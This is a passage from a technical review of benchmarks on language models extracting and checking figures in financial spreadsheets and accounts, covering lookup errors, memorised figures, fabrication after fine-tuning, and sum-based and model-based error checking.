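On one item, a model can copy every figure correctly and still get the answer wrong. According to the commentary, Fund V acquired a 90% interest in a venture that bought the Mohawk Commons shopping centre for $62.1 million. The masked figure is the $20.2 million the fund paid for its interest.

The venture had borrowed part of the purchase price. A table lists an ownership share of 18.1% in Mohawk Commons and a corresponding share of the mortgage, $7.2 million. The calculation, in millions of dollars, is:

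```
Whole mortgage:             7.2 / 0.181   = 39.78
Price minus mortgage:       62.1 - 39.78  = 22.32
Fund V's 90% of the rest:   22.32 x 0.9   = 20.09
```

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected $20.2 million. It cut the mortgage figure to one decimal place, 39.7, which leaves 22.4 and then 20.2. A model that kept all the decimals would answer 20.1, and the matching rule would mark that wrong. The printed inputs are rounded, so they are consistent with any answer from about 19.7 to 20.5. The calculation also assumes that the mortgage in the table was the same size when the venture bought the property.

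GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 left the debt out of the calculation. They multiplied 62.1 by 0.9 and answered $55.9 million, nearly three times the correct amount. The multiplication was correct, so a calculator would not have helped. Checking that every number they used appears in the document would not have caught the omission either.

### Spreadsheets from private funds

FinSheet-Bench tests a less familiar type of document, the spreadsheets that private equity funds send prospective investors about the companies they buy. Funds share these files under confidentiality agreements, so few are public. Each row usually describes a company that the fund owns, with columns for figures such as its value and debt at purchase. These spreadsheets are not balance sheets, but they also rely on headings, subtotals and position.

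The eight base files that Ravnik and colleagues modelled on real layouts have 34 to 152 companies in three to nine funds. The other 16 are variants, two for each base file, with about a third of the rows removed and a changed layout. The researchers merged headers, split columns, added blank rows or moved the fund's name, for example. This invented extract shows the same companies in two layouts, with commas between cells:

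```
INVENTED EXAMPLE: fund name in a column

Fund,Company,Value at purchase
Fund I,Alder,120
Fund I,Birch,80
Fund II,Cedar,200

INVENTED EXAMPLE: fund name in a separate row

Company,Value at purchase
Fund I,
Alder,120
Birch,80
Average,100
Fund II,
Cedar,200
```

In the second layout, the model has to link Birch to Fund I. If it treats the average row as a company, it will count three companies instead of two and get a total of 300 instead of 200. But when asked for Fund I's average, the model can copy it from that row instead of calculating it.

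The models received each whole spreadsheet as text and answered up to 22 questions about it. Ravnik and colleagues used a minimal prompt with no examples. These were the results in March 2026:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking on | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.7% |
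| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 33.6% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's score covers only the 18 files that were short enough for it. The type of question made as much difference as the model. In this table, EBITDA means earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation:

| Question type | Example | All ten | Best three |
|---|---|---|---|
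| Simple lookup | What was this company's value at purchase? | 89.1% | 93.6% |
| List extraction | Which companies are in the newest fund? | 85.5% | 93.3% |
| Filtering | Which funds have unsold investments? | 70.9% | 84.1% |
| Aggregation | What is the average value at purchase in each fund? | 53.7% | 76.2% |
| Counting | How many unsold investments does each fund have? | 41.7% | 66.7% |
| Sorting | Rank all companies by EBITDA at purchase | 37.5% | 79.2% |
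| Complex aggregation | What is the median ratio of net debt to EBITDA? | 19.6% | 33.3% |

The grading accepted numbers up to 5% off, so it too would have accepted $520,000 for property of $500,000. Another reason to doubt the sorting scores is that the rule-based part of the grading ignored the order of lists, so it could accept the right companies in the wrong order. Language models graded most of the list answers, and the paper does not make clear how strictly they checked the order.

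### The apparent fall from 82.4% to 48.6%

The paper's abstract gives two scores that cover different models and files. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 82.4% on all 24 files, while 48.6% is the average of all models on the largest spreadsheet, which has 152 companies. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82% on that spreadsheet, so the two figures do not show a drop in its score.

The models averaged about 68% across all 24 files and about 19 percentage points less on the largest one. GPT-5.2 with reasoning and Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking each fell from about 80% overall to 55% on that file. The file has 22 questions, and the gap between these two models and Gemini is six answers.

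### Layout, size and arithmetic

Larger files were harder on average, but for the three best models, file length accounted for only about 30% of the variation in accuracy between files. Across all models, the average score was 70.7% on a spreadsheet with 114 companies and 56.8% on one with only 34.

The clearest evidence about layout comes from two variants of one spreadsheet. Both have about 59 companies, five funds and 21 questions, but the average score was 55.2% on one and 86.2% on the other. Ravnik and colleagues' appendix shows that they removed the fund column from both variants, so its removal can't explain the gap, though they suggest it made the lower-scoring variant harder.

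The easier variant had averages under each fund, which may have turned some calculations into lookups. It also had blank columns between groups of figures, while the harder one was missing several columns of data. But summary rows don't always seem to help. A variant of the largest spreadsheet with averages and medians for every fund scored 63.1%, slightly below one of the same size without them. The experiment shows that layout probably matters a great deal, but because it changed several features at once, it doesn't show which ones cause the errors.

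The low scores on calculations may come from misreading the table rather than from bad arithmetic. To average 20 companies' values, a model must find all 20, so small lookup error rates add up, as they do when a system copies a whole balance sheet. The model must also identify where each fund begins and ends. Counting requires almost no arithmetic, yet even the three best models got only 66.7% of the counting questions right.

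Ravnik and colleagues think most failures come from reasoning and would persist no matter how the models received the spreadsheet. Their scores by question type can't establish this, because a wrong average looks the same whether the model misread a value or added badly. They leave an experiment that would separate these errors for future work.

### Finding the source of a wrong answer

Other studies come closer to separating lookup from calculation. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on financial calculations alone. Mistral-7B got 29% of 100 problems right, while GPT-5 got 98% of the 50 it received. A leading model is therefore unlikely to get a short calculation wrong, though it may still struggle with a median over 150 companies.

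When a program does the arithmetic, reading errors make up a larger share of the remaining errors. In *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026), arithmetic errors on FinQA, a set of calculation questions about company reports, fell from 208 to 25, mainly because the model wrote code for the calculations. Better document search cut extraction errors by only 34.2%, and errors on questions that needed several tables or documents barely changed, going from 76 to 77. *FinMMDocR* (2025) similarly attributes only five of 100 errors on financial documents to arithmetic, and finds that trouble understanding the document was the most common cause.

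*Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) also used code on FinQA. By contrast, only 9% of the 100 errors it examined came from retrieving the wrong facts. Most were errors of logic, such as giving a signed difference when the question called for an absolute one. The share of lookup errors evidently depends on how well a system searches and on how researchers classify its mistakes.

Scoring only the final answer also misses some lookup errors. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to check the reasoning of small open models for wrong or omitted table values. They found at least one such error in 33.57% of Qwen3-8B's responses to FinQA. More than half of those responses still reached the right answer, for example because the wrong value did not affect it. An analyst who reuses the intermediate figures could therefore copy an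 error even when the final answer is correct.

Newer models have not solved the problem of choosing the right quantity. In October 2026, *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues) tested systems built on models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The systems had to build workbooks, so they mainly misread instructions rather than tables. On one task, when asked how much cash share capital had brought in ($26.4 million), seven systems gave the balance of share capital ($933.6 million). Systems based on Claude and GPT models made far fewer building errors than weaker ones, but no fewer misreadings.

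Ravnik and colleagues propose separating lookup from calculation. A model would first identify the columns and the boundaries between funds, then extract one company's row at a time, and a program would do all the calculations. They have not tested this, but four of the five best models made no errors when asked for a single company's value at purchase. The first step may be the hardest, since even top models got only 83% of answers right when asked how many funds a spreadsheet contained.

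## Remembered figures in place of the figures supplied

The lookup errors described so far return a figure from the wrong place in the document. A model can also return a figure from its training data. If the company is famous, the model may recall an amount from an older report. If a sentence follows a familiar pattern, such as "The company generated operating cash flow of", the model may finish it with a generic amount that belongs to no particular company.

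Remembered figures do the most harm when a company has restated its accounts. Suppose a well-known company reports 2024 inventory of $255 million, then finds an error and restates the figure as $238 million a year later. A model that learned the first figure may return it when asked about the new report. Many websites will still show the old figure, so a quick search would seem to confirm it.

### What models remember

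In *The Memorization Problem* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu asked GPT-4o for economic and market figures without giving it a document. The model's training data ended in October 2023. For the monthly US unemployment rate from 1990 to September 2023, its answers were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points. For the daily close of the S&P 500 share index, the average error was 0.61% before the training data ended and 16.87% after, which suggests the earlier accuracy came from memory.

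GPT-4o's recall was more accurate for large companies than for small ones. Its average error on month-end share prices from 2014 to September 2023 was 3.16% for the largest of five size groups and 15.24% for the smallest.

Many websites repeat share prices and unemployment rates, but fewer repeat a line from a company's accounts. In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked models for the annual revenue of 17,621 US-listed companies between 1980 and 2022, and counted an answer as right if it was within 10%. Llama-3-70B was right for 54.17% of companies in 2017 but only 6.32% in 1995.

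When a company's market value was ten times higher, the odds of a right answer from Llama-3-70B were about 2.7 times higher. The odds of a wrong number were also about 1.2 times higher, because the model less often declined to answer. Answers within 10% of the correct figure counted as right, so even these may be too inaccurate for extraction.

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when testing 38 models on scholarly references. Recall improved with model size and with how often the training data covered the topic. Models larger than Llama-3-70B probably remember more company accounts too.

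### How recall inflates test scores

Suppose a model finds the right cell 80% of the time and, for famous companies, remembers the correct figure in half of the remaining cases. It will score 90% on famous companies and 80% on private companies whose accounts were never in its training data. A bank that tests the model only on famous companies will overestimate how well it reads the accounts of private borrowers.

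The same problem affects tests of trading strategies. In *Profit Mirage* (2025), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 correctly answered an average of 85.37% of questions about past prices from memory. A strategy that relies on such a model can appear to predict prices that the model has memorized.

Hiding the company's name may not stop a model from using remembered figures. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the names, numbers, dates and places in chief executives' opening remarks to investors, GPT-4o still identified the company in 65.77% of cases for large companies and 30.90% for small ones. Companies may be harder to identify from tables of figures. In *EDINET-Bench* (2025), models identified the company behind Japanese financial statements at most 5% of the time, but this may be because they know less about Japanese companies.

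A safer approach is to test a model on accounts published after its training data ended, but the tester then has to collect new accounts for each new model.

### Changing the figures on the page

A more direct test is to change the figures in a filing and see which ones the model returns. Du and Tang (2025), in *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets*, did this with questions about US annual reports. The questions asked for total assets, net income or one of three ratios. The researchers replaced the figures needed for each answer and recalculated the ratios. In some versions, they also put the original figures back as decoys, labelled with an earlier period, another unit or one segment of the business. This is what the change might look like for the invented company:

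```
INVENTED EXAMPLE

Original:             Total assets, 2025: 1,200
Altered:              Total assets, 2025: 1,460
Altered, with decoy:  Total assets, 2025: 1,460
                      Total assets, 2024: 1,200
```

A model that follows the page answers 1,460, and one that relies on memory answers 1,200.

Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, answered 99 questions. They got 99.7% right without decoys and 99.5% with them. When given no figures, the models always declined to answer.

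This is good evidence that current models tend to use a supplied figure over a remembered one. But the models received short extracts that contained the answer, so they hardly had to search for it. They may use remembered figures more often when they can't find the right cell.

In another part of the study, a search program selected passages from the reports and preserved the rows and columns of their tables. The models then gave a correct and properly supported answer only 58.8% of the time. In another 10.6% of responses, the value was correct but the cited passages did not fully support it. Some of those values may have come from memory, but a model that read the right figure and cited the wrong passage would produce the same result.

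Evidence from outside finance is mixed. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) describes studies in which models relied too much on memory and others in which they followed the supplied text. In *LastingBench* (2025), researchers rewrote questions so that the original answer was no longer right. On one test set, Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, still gave the original answer to 40% of the rewritten questions.

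A newer study, *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), found that models scored only 0.05 points lower, on a scale from 1 to 5, when writing text from false data than from true data. The effect was three to four times larger when a different language model did the grading.

A firm could run a fuller version of Du and Tang's test by changing the amounts on a famous company's whole balance sheet, keeping the layout and making sure the totals still add up. A model that returns the original amount has relied on memory, while one that returns another amount from the altered sheet has misread the page. The drop in accuracy between the original and altered sheets would show roughly how much of the original score came from recall.

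Asking models for evidence also helps. *Show Your Work* (2026) required small models to name the page and quote the exact line that contained each figure. Most wrong answers that passed the automatic check came from the correct line but had the wrong unit or column. A remembered figure that differs from the filing would usually fail such a check because it wouldn't appear in the quoted line.

### Training a model to write like a financial report

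General models seldom fabricate figures when they have the filing, as the test on 5,000 annual reports showed. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a particular task, can make fabrication much more common. Li and Liu (2026) demonstrated this in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a seven-billion-parameter model.

The researchers trained one copy on about 1,000 examples of financial writing, such as summaries and lists of risk factors. They trained a second copy on the same examples plus 500 questions and answers about financial concepts and 2,000 calculations. They then asked each model to summarise 240 short passages, of which they had generated 160 and taken 80 from real annual reports. Half of the passages contained no absolute amounts, though some of these had percentages.

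Li and Liu sort unsupported claims into three levels by how hard they are to detect. Suppose the passage reads "Demand for the company's products grew in 2025":

| Level | Invented claim in the summary | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Overt: an amount with a currency | "Revenue was USD 1.3 billion" | Search for a currency next to a number |
| Covert-explicit: an amount without a currency | "Revenue reached 3.3 billion" | Extract each number and look for it in the passage |
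| Covert-implicit: a claim about quantity with no amount | "Debt levels remained stable" | Compare the meaning of the claim with the passage |

A program checked the summaries for all three. These are the percentages of summaries that it flagged:

| Model | Overt | Covert-explicit | Covert-implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.4 | 3.3 | 17.9 |
| Trained on financial style | 82.5 | 34.6 | 3.8 |
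| Trained on style, concepts and calculations | 90.8 | 45.8 | 13.3 |

The study's abstract gives 98% for overt fabrication by the last model, but the results tables consistently give 90.8%, which matches the count of 218 out of 240 summaries.

Most of the base model's 5.4% is false alarms. (The paper's counts, 15 out of 240, give 6.3%.) In 14 of the 15 flagged summaries, the researchers found that the model had correctly copied the amounts from annual report excerpts. The model's 17.9% for covert-implicit claims comes mainly from accurate paraphrases. The program also missed nearly half of the covert claims that two people had both identified in a sample they checked.

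The passages without amounts give the clearest comparison, since any amount in their summaries must be invented. The base model invented an amount in 0.8% of these summaries, the style-trained model in 96.7%, and the model with the additional training in 90.0%.

### Did the numerical training make it worse?

Li and Liu conclude that training on numbers increases fabrication. The overall rates support this, but the results for each type of passage are less clear. These are the rates of overt fabrication:

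| Passages | Number | Style only | Style, concepts and calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, without amounts | 80 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Generated, with amounts | 80 | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| Real, without amounts | 40 | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| Real, with amounts | 40 | 90.0% | 85.0% |

The whole increase comes from generated passages with amounts. On the real excerpts, the rate fell from 90% to 77.5% after the additional training. The training combined concepts with calculations, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the calculations.

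The copy with numerical training had 3.5 times as many training examples as the style-only copy, so the amount of training could also explain the difference. To test this, the researchers trained a control on 3,500 examples of financial style alone. Its overt fabrication rate was 64.6%, 26.2 percentage points below the rate for the copy with numerical training. The researchers attribute this gap to the content of the training.

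However, the control repeated one sentence pattern until it reached the length limit on all 27 generated passages for which the researchers report this check. It mostly repeated correct figures, which left little room for invented ones. The control's 64.6% rate is therefore probably too low, and the gap too large. Li and Liu accept that repetition lowered this rate but say that it didn't affect the gap. That can't be right, because they calculate the gap from the same rate. A comparison on real excerpts alone would be fairer, since the control rarely repeated itself there.

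Weak arithmetic doesn't explain the fabrication. A separate copy trained only on calculations got 16 of 50 problems right to within 1%, while the base model got none right. Yet it was the base model that rarely invented amounts. The calculation examples taught the model to produce numbers but gave it no practice in leaving them out.

### The same amount in unrelated summaries

Many of the invented amounts recurred in summaries of unrelated passages, which Li and Liu call template injection. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the style-trained model's summaries, and "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the summaries from the model with numerical training. Neither amount appeared in any of the base model's summaries.

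One passage, from Nvidia's annual report, gave data centre revenue growth of 142% but no amounts. The base model repeated the 142%. The style-trained model gave revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of USD 1038 million. The model with numerical training also gave revenue of USD 1.3 billion, but with growth of 11% and operating cash flow of USD 1011 million. The passage covered the 2025 financial year and the base model dates from 2023, so the models can't have memorised these figures from Nvidia's accounts for that year.

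The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" was even more common and appeared in 97% of the style-trained model's summaries. Repeating this phrase is weaker evidence of fabrication than repeating an amount, because the phrase is appropriate when the passage gives the cash flow.

The researchers did not trace the repeated amounts to particular training examples. The model probably repeated them because the examples were too uniform. If most of them included revenue, growth and cash flow, the model would learn that every summary needs all three. More varied examples, including some that leave out missing amounts, might prevent this, but the researchers did not test them.

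A firm can check for template injection by running a fine-tuned model on unrelated documents and counting repeated amounts. Li and Liu suggest treating any numerical pattern that appears in more than 10% of outputs as a warning sign. Blocking the known patterns would not be enough, because 16 of the 33 summaries without them from the model with numerical training still had an overt fabrication.

These rates come from a small model writing summaries of passages, two thirds of them synthetic, so they may not apply to larger or newer models, or to systems that extract figures from balance sheets. Style training improved the model's scores for extracting key points, from 3.8 to 4.9 out of 5, and risk factors, from 3.6 to 4.4, while its summary score fell from 4.7 to 1.6. Each score is an average over only ten outputs, and the extraction tasks did not involve copying figures from a table. A bank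 that fine-tunes a small model on its own reports should therefore test it on balance sheets that lack some of the requested items, and check that it leaves those fields blank.

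## Checking the accounts for errors

Unlike most documents, accounts contain many figures that must add up, so a program can catch invented and misread figures by checking the sums. It can do this without a language model and without knowing the correct figures. The check works best when a system has extracted every line in a sum and only one figure is wrong, but it misses errors that affect a whole table in the same way. Language models can also check accounts, but in a test from May 2026, most of the models tested flagged nearly all the correct accounts as wrong.

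### Which misreadings break a sum

The invented balance sheet has four sums for each year, and note 12 adds a fifth. For 2025, in thousands of dollars, they are:

```
Current assets:            120 + 340 + 240 = 700
Total assets:              700 + 500       = 1,200
Total liabilities:         270 + 420       = 690
Liabilities plus equity:   690 + 510       = 1,200
Equity (note 12):          560 - 50        = 510
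```

A single wrong figure breaks at least one of them:

| Misreading or fabrication | Sum with the wrong figure | Printed total |
|---|---|---|
| Receivables read as 840 | 120 + 840 + 240 = 1,200 | 700 |
| Inventory taken from 2024 | 120 + 340 + 255 = 715 | 700 |
| Inventory invented as 287 | 120 + 340 + 287 = 747 | 700 |
| Note number read as equity | 690 + 12 = 702 | 1,200 |
| Losses copied without brackets | 560 + 50 = 610 | 510 |

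The size of the gap and the number of sums that fail can help identify the error. A wrong sign produces a gap of twice the amount, so misreading the sign on losses of 50 leaves a gap of 100. If the model misreads total current assets as 780, two sums fail, because that figure is the total of one sum and an item in another. If it misreads receivables, only one sum fails, and the error could be in any of the three items or in the subtotal.

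Three other errors leave every sum on the balance sheet intact:

| Error | Current assets | Total assets | Total liabilities | Liabilities plus equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receivables and inventory swapped | 120 + 240 + 340 = 700 | 700 + 500 = 1,200 | 270 + 420 = 690 | 690 + 510 = 1,200 |
| 2024 column returned as 2025 | 95 + 310 + 255 = 660 | 660 + 520 = 1,180 | 295 + 400 = 695 | 695 + 485 = 1,180 |
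| "In thousands" missed throughout | $120 + $340 + $240 = $700 | $700 + $500 = $1,200 | $270 + $420 = $690 | $690 + $510 = $1,200 |

The swap passes because the order of the items doesn't affect their sum. The 2024 column passes because it is a correct balance sheet for another date. A parent company's own balance sheet would also pass, even if the user wanted the whole group's. Missing "in thousands" divides both sides of every sum by a thousand, so the sums still hold. If the model gets the scale wrong for inventory alone, the sum fails, since 120,000 + 340,000 + 240 is 460,240, not 700,000. But the chatbots in the Swiss test usually got the scale wrong for a whole table, so the scale errors that the sums don't catch may be more common.

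Comparing the figures with last year's can reveal that a model read the wrong column or the wrong scale. The swap of inventory and receivables is harder to notice because it makes inventory appear to rise by 33% and receivables appear to fall by 23%, which are unusual but possible changes.

Rounding can make correct figures fail the test. If the three current assets are really 120.4, 340.4 and 240.4, the company prints 120, 340 and 240, which add up to 700, but the correctly rounded total is 701. A checker therefore needs some tolerance, but too much lets errors through. With a tolerance of 1%, inventory misread as 246 would pass on the invented sheet because the sum would be 706.

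### A single figure has nothing to add up to

If an analyst asks only for inventory and receives 255, the system can't check that answer against a total until it also extracts cash, receivables and total current assets, any of which may be wrong. If the model gets each figure right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, inventory is wrong in 3% of cases, but the sum fails in about 11%, usually because of one of the other three figures. This is no drawback for a database that stores all four figures, but an analyst who needs only inventory would investigate many errors that don't affect it.

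A figure may also appear elsewhere in the report. *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (2025) found that companies mention over 20% of the numerical facts in disclosure documents more than once. Comparing the repeated figures can reveal errors that sums miss. For example, a note that gives inventory as 240 would reveal the swap. Repeats are hard to find because a document with 3,000 numbers has about 4.5 million possible pairs, and most equal numbers are unrelated.

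Checks based on totals are also useful when nobody has the correct figures, as with the Indian budget documents in *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025). *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) argues that catching otherwise unnoticed errors this way can matter more than average accuracy.

The more of the accounts a system extracts, the more checks it can run. *Long-Horizon Forecasting of Complete Financial Statements with Forma* (2026) lists 26 exact identities for quarterly accounts, 13 of them on the balance sheet. In one, cash, inventory, receivables and other current assets add up to total current assets. Without other current assets, the sum would be too low for any company that has prepaid expenses or similar assets.

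### Fifteen rules and thirty rules

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) measured how well fixed rules and language models find errors in accounts. The test uses the annual accounts of 43 large US companies, rebuilt from their XBRL data. Each set contains a balance sheet, an income statement (revenue and expenses for the year) and a cash flow statement (money coming in and going out). Panda made 1,942 faulty versions by changing one figure in each, usually by 0.5% to 20% of its true value.

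A program first checked 15 relations, such as assets equalling liabilities plus equity. It raised no false alarms on the 43 correct sets and caught 52.8% of the planted errors. The rate depended heavily on the type of error:

| Planted error | Cases | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Two statements disagree, for example on net income | 738 | 100% |
| A sum within a statement fails | 516 | 31.0% |
| A figure disagrees with the previous year's accounts | 516 | 14.2% |
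| Any one figure changes by a set percentage | 172 | 32.0% |

Much of the overall rate comes from the first type, which a program can detect only if it has more than one statement. For a firm that extracts only balance sheets, the 31.0% figure is probably a better guide.

At the strictest tolerance, 0.01%, the program's ability to catch an error depended on whether a rule covered the changed figure, and very little on the size of the error. The program caught fewer errors at looser tolerances, 38.6% at 1% and 21.5% at 5%.

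Panda then extended the program to 30 relations. It caught every planted error but also flagged all 43 correct sets, so the extra relations made it useless for telling correct sets from wrong ones.

The extra rules failed because the rebuilt statements leave out many items. For example, cash from investing activities includes spending on equipment, purchases and sales of businesses, and sales of investments, but Panda's data contained only spending on equipment. A rule that equates that item with the total can be off by more than 1,000% even when the company's accounts are correct.

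This problem comes partly from how Panda built the test. The statements contain an average of 37 current-year figures, chosen because they match common XBRL concepts, while a company's own balance sheet normally lists everything that goes into its totals. A system that copies every line from the page could therefore use many of the sums that failed here, but one that extracts a fixed list of common items would have the same problem as Panda's program.

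The absence of false alarms with 15 rules also partly reflects how Panda chose the rules and prepared the data. Panda chose relations that held exactly in the correct data and discarded companies whose data failed basic checks. Where a company did not report total liabilities, Panda calculated them by subtracting equity from total assets, so the main identity could not fail. The same rules might well raise false alarms on accounts that have not been filtered and filled in this way.

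### Language models as checkers

A language model that knows some accounting might recognise when a missing item explains a gap. To test this, Panda asked models whether each of 105 sets of accounts contained an error. Of these, 43 were correct and 62 had an error planted in a visible figure. Fourteen models completed the test between March and May 2026. In the table, recall is the share of faulty sets that a checker flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of correct sets that it flagged.

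| Checker | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Program with 15 rules | 51.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% |

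Nine of the 14 models flagged at least 95% of the correct accounts as containing errors. The seven in the last row flagged every set, so their answers carried no information, yet each scored 59% on accuracy because 59% of the sets contained an error. Comparing checkers therefore requires both columns.

GPT-4.1 raised one of these false alarms on Cisco's accounts. It correctly added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, but reported an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion was in current assets that the shortened statement did not list, such as prepaid expenses. On Amazon's accounts, GPT-4.1 subtracted tax from income before tax and got $60.9 billion, while net income was $77.7 billion. Items missing from the statement explained this difference too.

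Panda found that in 39 of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, the model did the arithmetic correctly but did not recognise that a list was incomplete. A calculator would not have prevented these errors.

#### Claude Sonnet 4 and the stray decimals

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score depended partly on a flaw in the test. Panda had changed figures by exact percentages without rounding them, so $532 million could become $534.66 million in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. Some of the model's explanations cited these odd decimals. When Panda rounded the altered figures like the rest, the model's recall fell to 79.0% (49 of the 62 errors), though it still raised no false alarms.

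The lower figure is the relevant one for extraction, because a model that mistakenly returns last year's inventory gives a normal amount with no stray decimals. Panda tested only two other models on the rounded version. Qwen 3's recall fell from 93.5% to 83.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick's stayed the same.

Even 79.0% may overstate how well Claude Sonnet 4 checks sums because, as Panda acknowledges, a model could notice a changed figure by remembering the original filing.

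It is also unclear why Claude Sonnet 4 did so much better than the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which flagged every correct set of accounts as containing errors. Panda suggests the cause could be differences in training, in how the models responded to the prompt, or in the default settings of the software used to run them.

### Did the prompt invite the false alarms?

The models received a checklist of relations to test, including "Does Cash + AR + Inventory = Total Current Assets?", where AR means accounts receivable. Another was that current assets plus property equal total assets. Both relations hold for the invented company but fail for any company with other kinds of assets. A model that follows the checklist literally will find false errors in the accounts of most large companies.

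This is a strong objection, and Panda largely accepts it. The prompt instructed the models to report only genuine errors, but it warned them only about rounding, not missing items. Panda also wrote a version of the prompt that tells models not to assume that the visible items account for a whole subtotal, but has not compared the models on it.

Two results suggest that the checklist does not fully explain the false alarms. With the same checklist, Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms and Gemma 3 flagged only nine of the 43 correct sets. MiniMax M2.5 also flagged every correct set when Panda replaced the checklist with a general instruction to look for inconsistencies. Panda tested the general instruction on only that model, however, so the false positive rates of 95–100% may not be typical of these models under other prompts.

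The better prompt might also hide real errors, because it lets the model attribute any gap to missing items. Suppose the model misreads Cisco's inventory by $1 billion. The visible items still add up to much less than the total, and nothing shows that the gap is $1 billion too large or too small. Only a complete list of items can reveal the error, which is another reason to extract every line.

### Planted errors and real misreadings

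Claude Sonnet 4 flagged none of the 43 correct sets, but with so few sets, its true false positive rate could be as high as 8.2% at the 95% confidence level. If a firm checked 1,000 balance sheets, 30 of which contained an error, the model would flag about 24 of the 30, given its recall of 79.0%. At a false positive rate of 8.2%, it would also flag about 80 of the 970 correct ones, so about three quarters of its warnings would be false.

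The errors Panda planted also differ from those models make when extracting figures. Each faulty set contained one figure changed by a percentage, up or down at random. A misreading usually returns another real figure, which may be 30% or 90% off. It may also affect a whole column. Panda planted no swapped rows, shifted columns or wrong scales, so the test gives no evidence about errors that leave every sum intact.

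Someone checking an extraction can also consult the original page, which the models in this test did not have. If the figures don't add up, a person or a second program can look at the page to see whether the model misread it.

A failed sum doesn't prove that the model misread anything, because the fault is sometimes in the company's own data. For *FinAuditing*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 4,545 error messages from predefined data-quality rules applied to the XBRL filings of 372 companies. These included 368 messages about suspect negative values and 260 about failed calculations.

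The same study asked 13 models to find a reported value and calculate what it should have been. The best, Fin-o1-14B, got 13.86% right. Many of its failures were answers in the wrong format, so the score understates how well it calculates, and stronger models have since appeared. A program that already has the figures and the rule can do the task without a language model.

### Finding an error and explaining it

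A warning is more useful if it identifies the line with the error. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, both now long out of date, could do this. They had GPT-4 insert four types of error into statements from S&P 500 companies: a missing row, a wrong number, an extra row, or a row in the wrong category. The models also received invented transactions that added up to the correct figure for each line.

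These are the results for statements with one error:

| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that the statement is wrong | 100% | 100% |
| Name the type of error | 76.4% | 89.9% |
| Identify the row | 41.8% | 73.7% |
| Cite the right accounting standard first | 13.7% | 26.2% |
| Complete every step of the audit | 2.5% | 4.1% |

The perfect detection scores are less informative than they appear, because the models were told in the prompt that the input "will be an incorrect financial statement". Both models also recognised every correct statement, which is harder to explain if the same prompt was used for those statements. The paper does not make clear whether it was.

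The last row of the table probably understates the models' ability, because to pass, a model had to do well at every step and reproduce the corrected table almost word for word. Wang and colleagues also scored the explanations by how closely they resembled a reference answer, which is a poor measure of whether they were right. The clearest evidence that models miss errors is that GPT-4 failed to identify the wrong row in about a quarter of cases, even when it had the transactions to compare. When a statement contained several errors, its score for identifying the wrong rows fell to 58.7%.

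A later benchmark, *FinRule-Bench* (Malarkkan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap without supplying transactions. It gave models real financial statements with planted violations of accounting rules, along with the rules themselves. In 80.1% of cases, GPT-4o, the best of the four models tested, correctly judged whether a statement broke any rule, but it named exactly the right set of broken rules in only 34.2%. When it had to say which one rule a statement broke, it was right 92.2% of the time for simple arithmetic rules, which were among the easiest, but only 15.9% of the time for rules that depend on several records.

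A firm can use this difference to divide the work. Fixed rules can test the sums and show which group of lines is wrong, while a language model might help with questions that need more than arithmetic, such as whether a row belongs under current assets. In Panda's test, however, even the program identified the right figure for only 62.6% of the errors it caught.

### Telling the model that the totals disagree

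One possible response to a failed sum is to report it to the model and ask it to try again. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this. Models built a balance sheet from invoices, bank statements and other documents, recording each transaction along the way. A program then added up the model's transactions, compared the result with its balance sheet, and reported any differences. The model could then revise its answer once.

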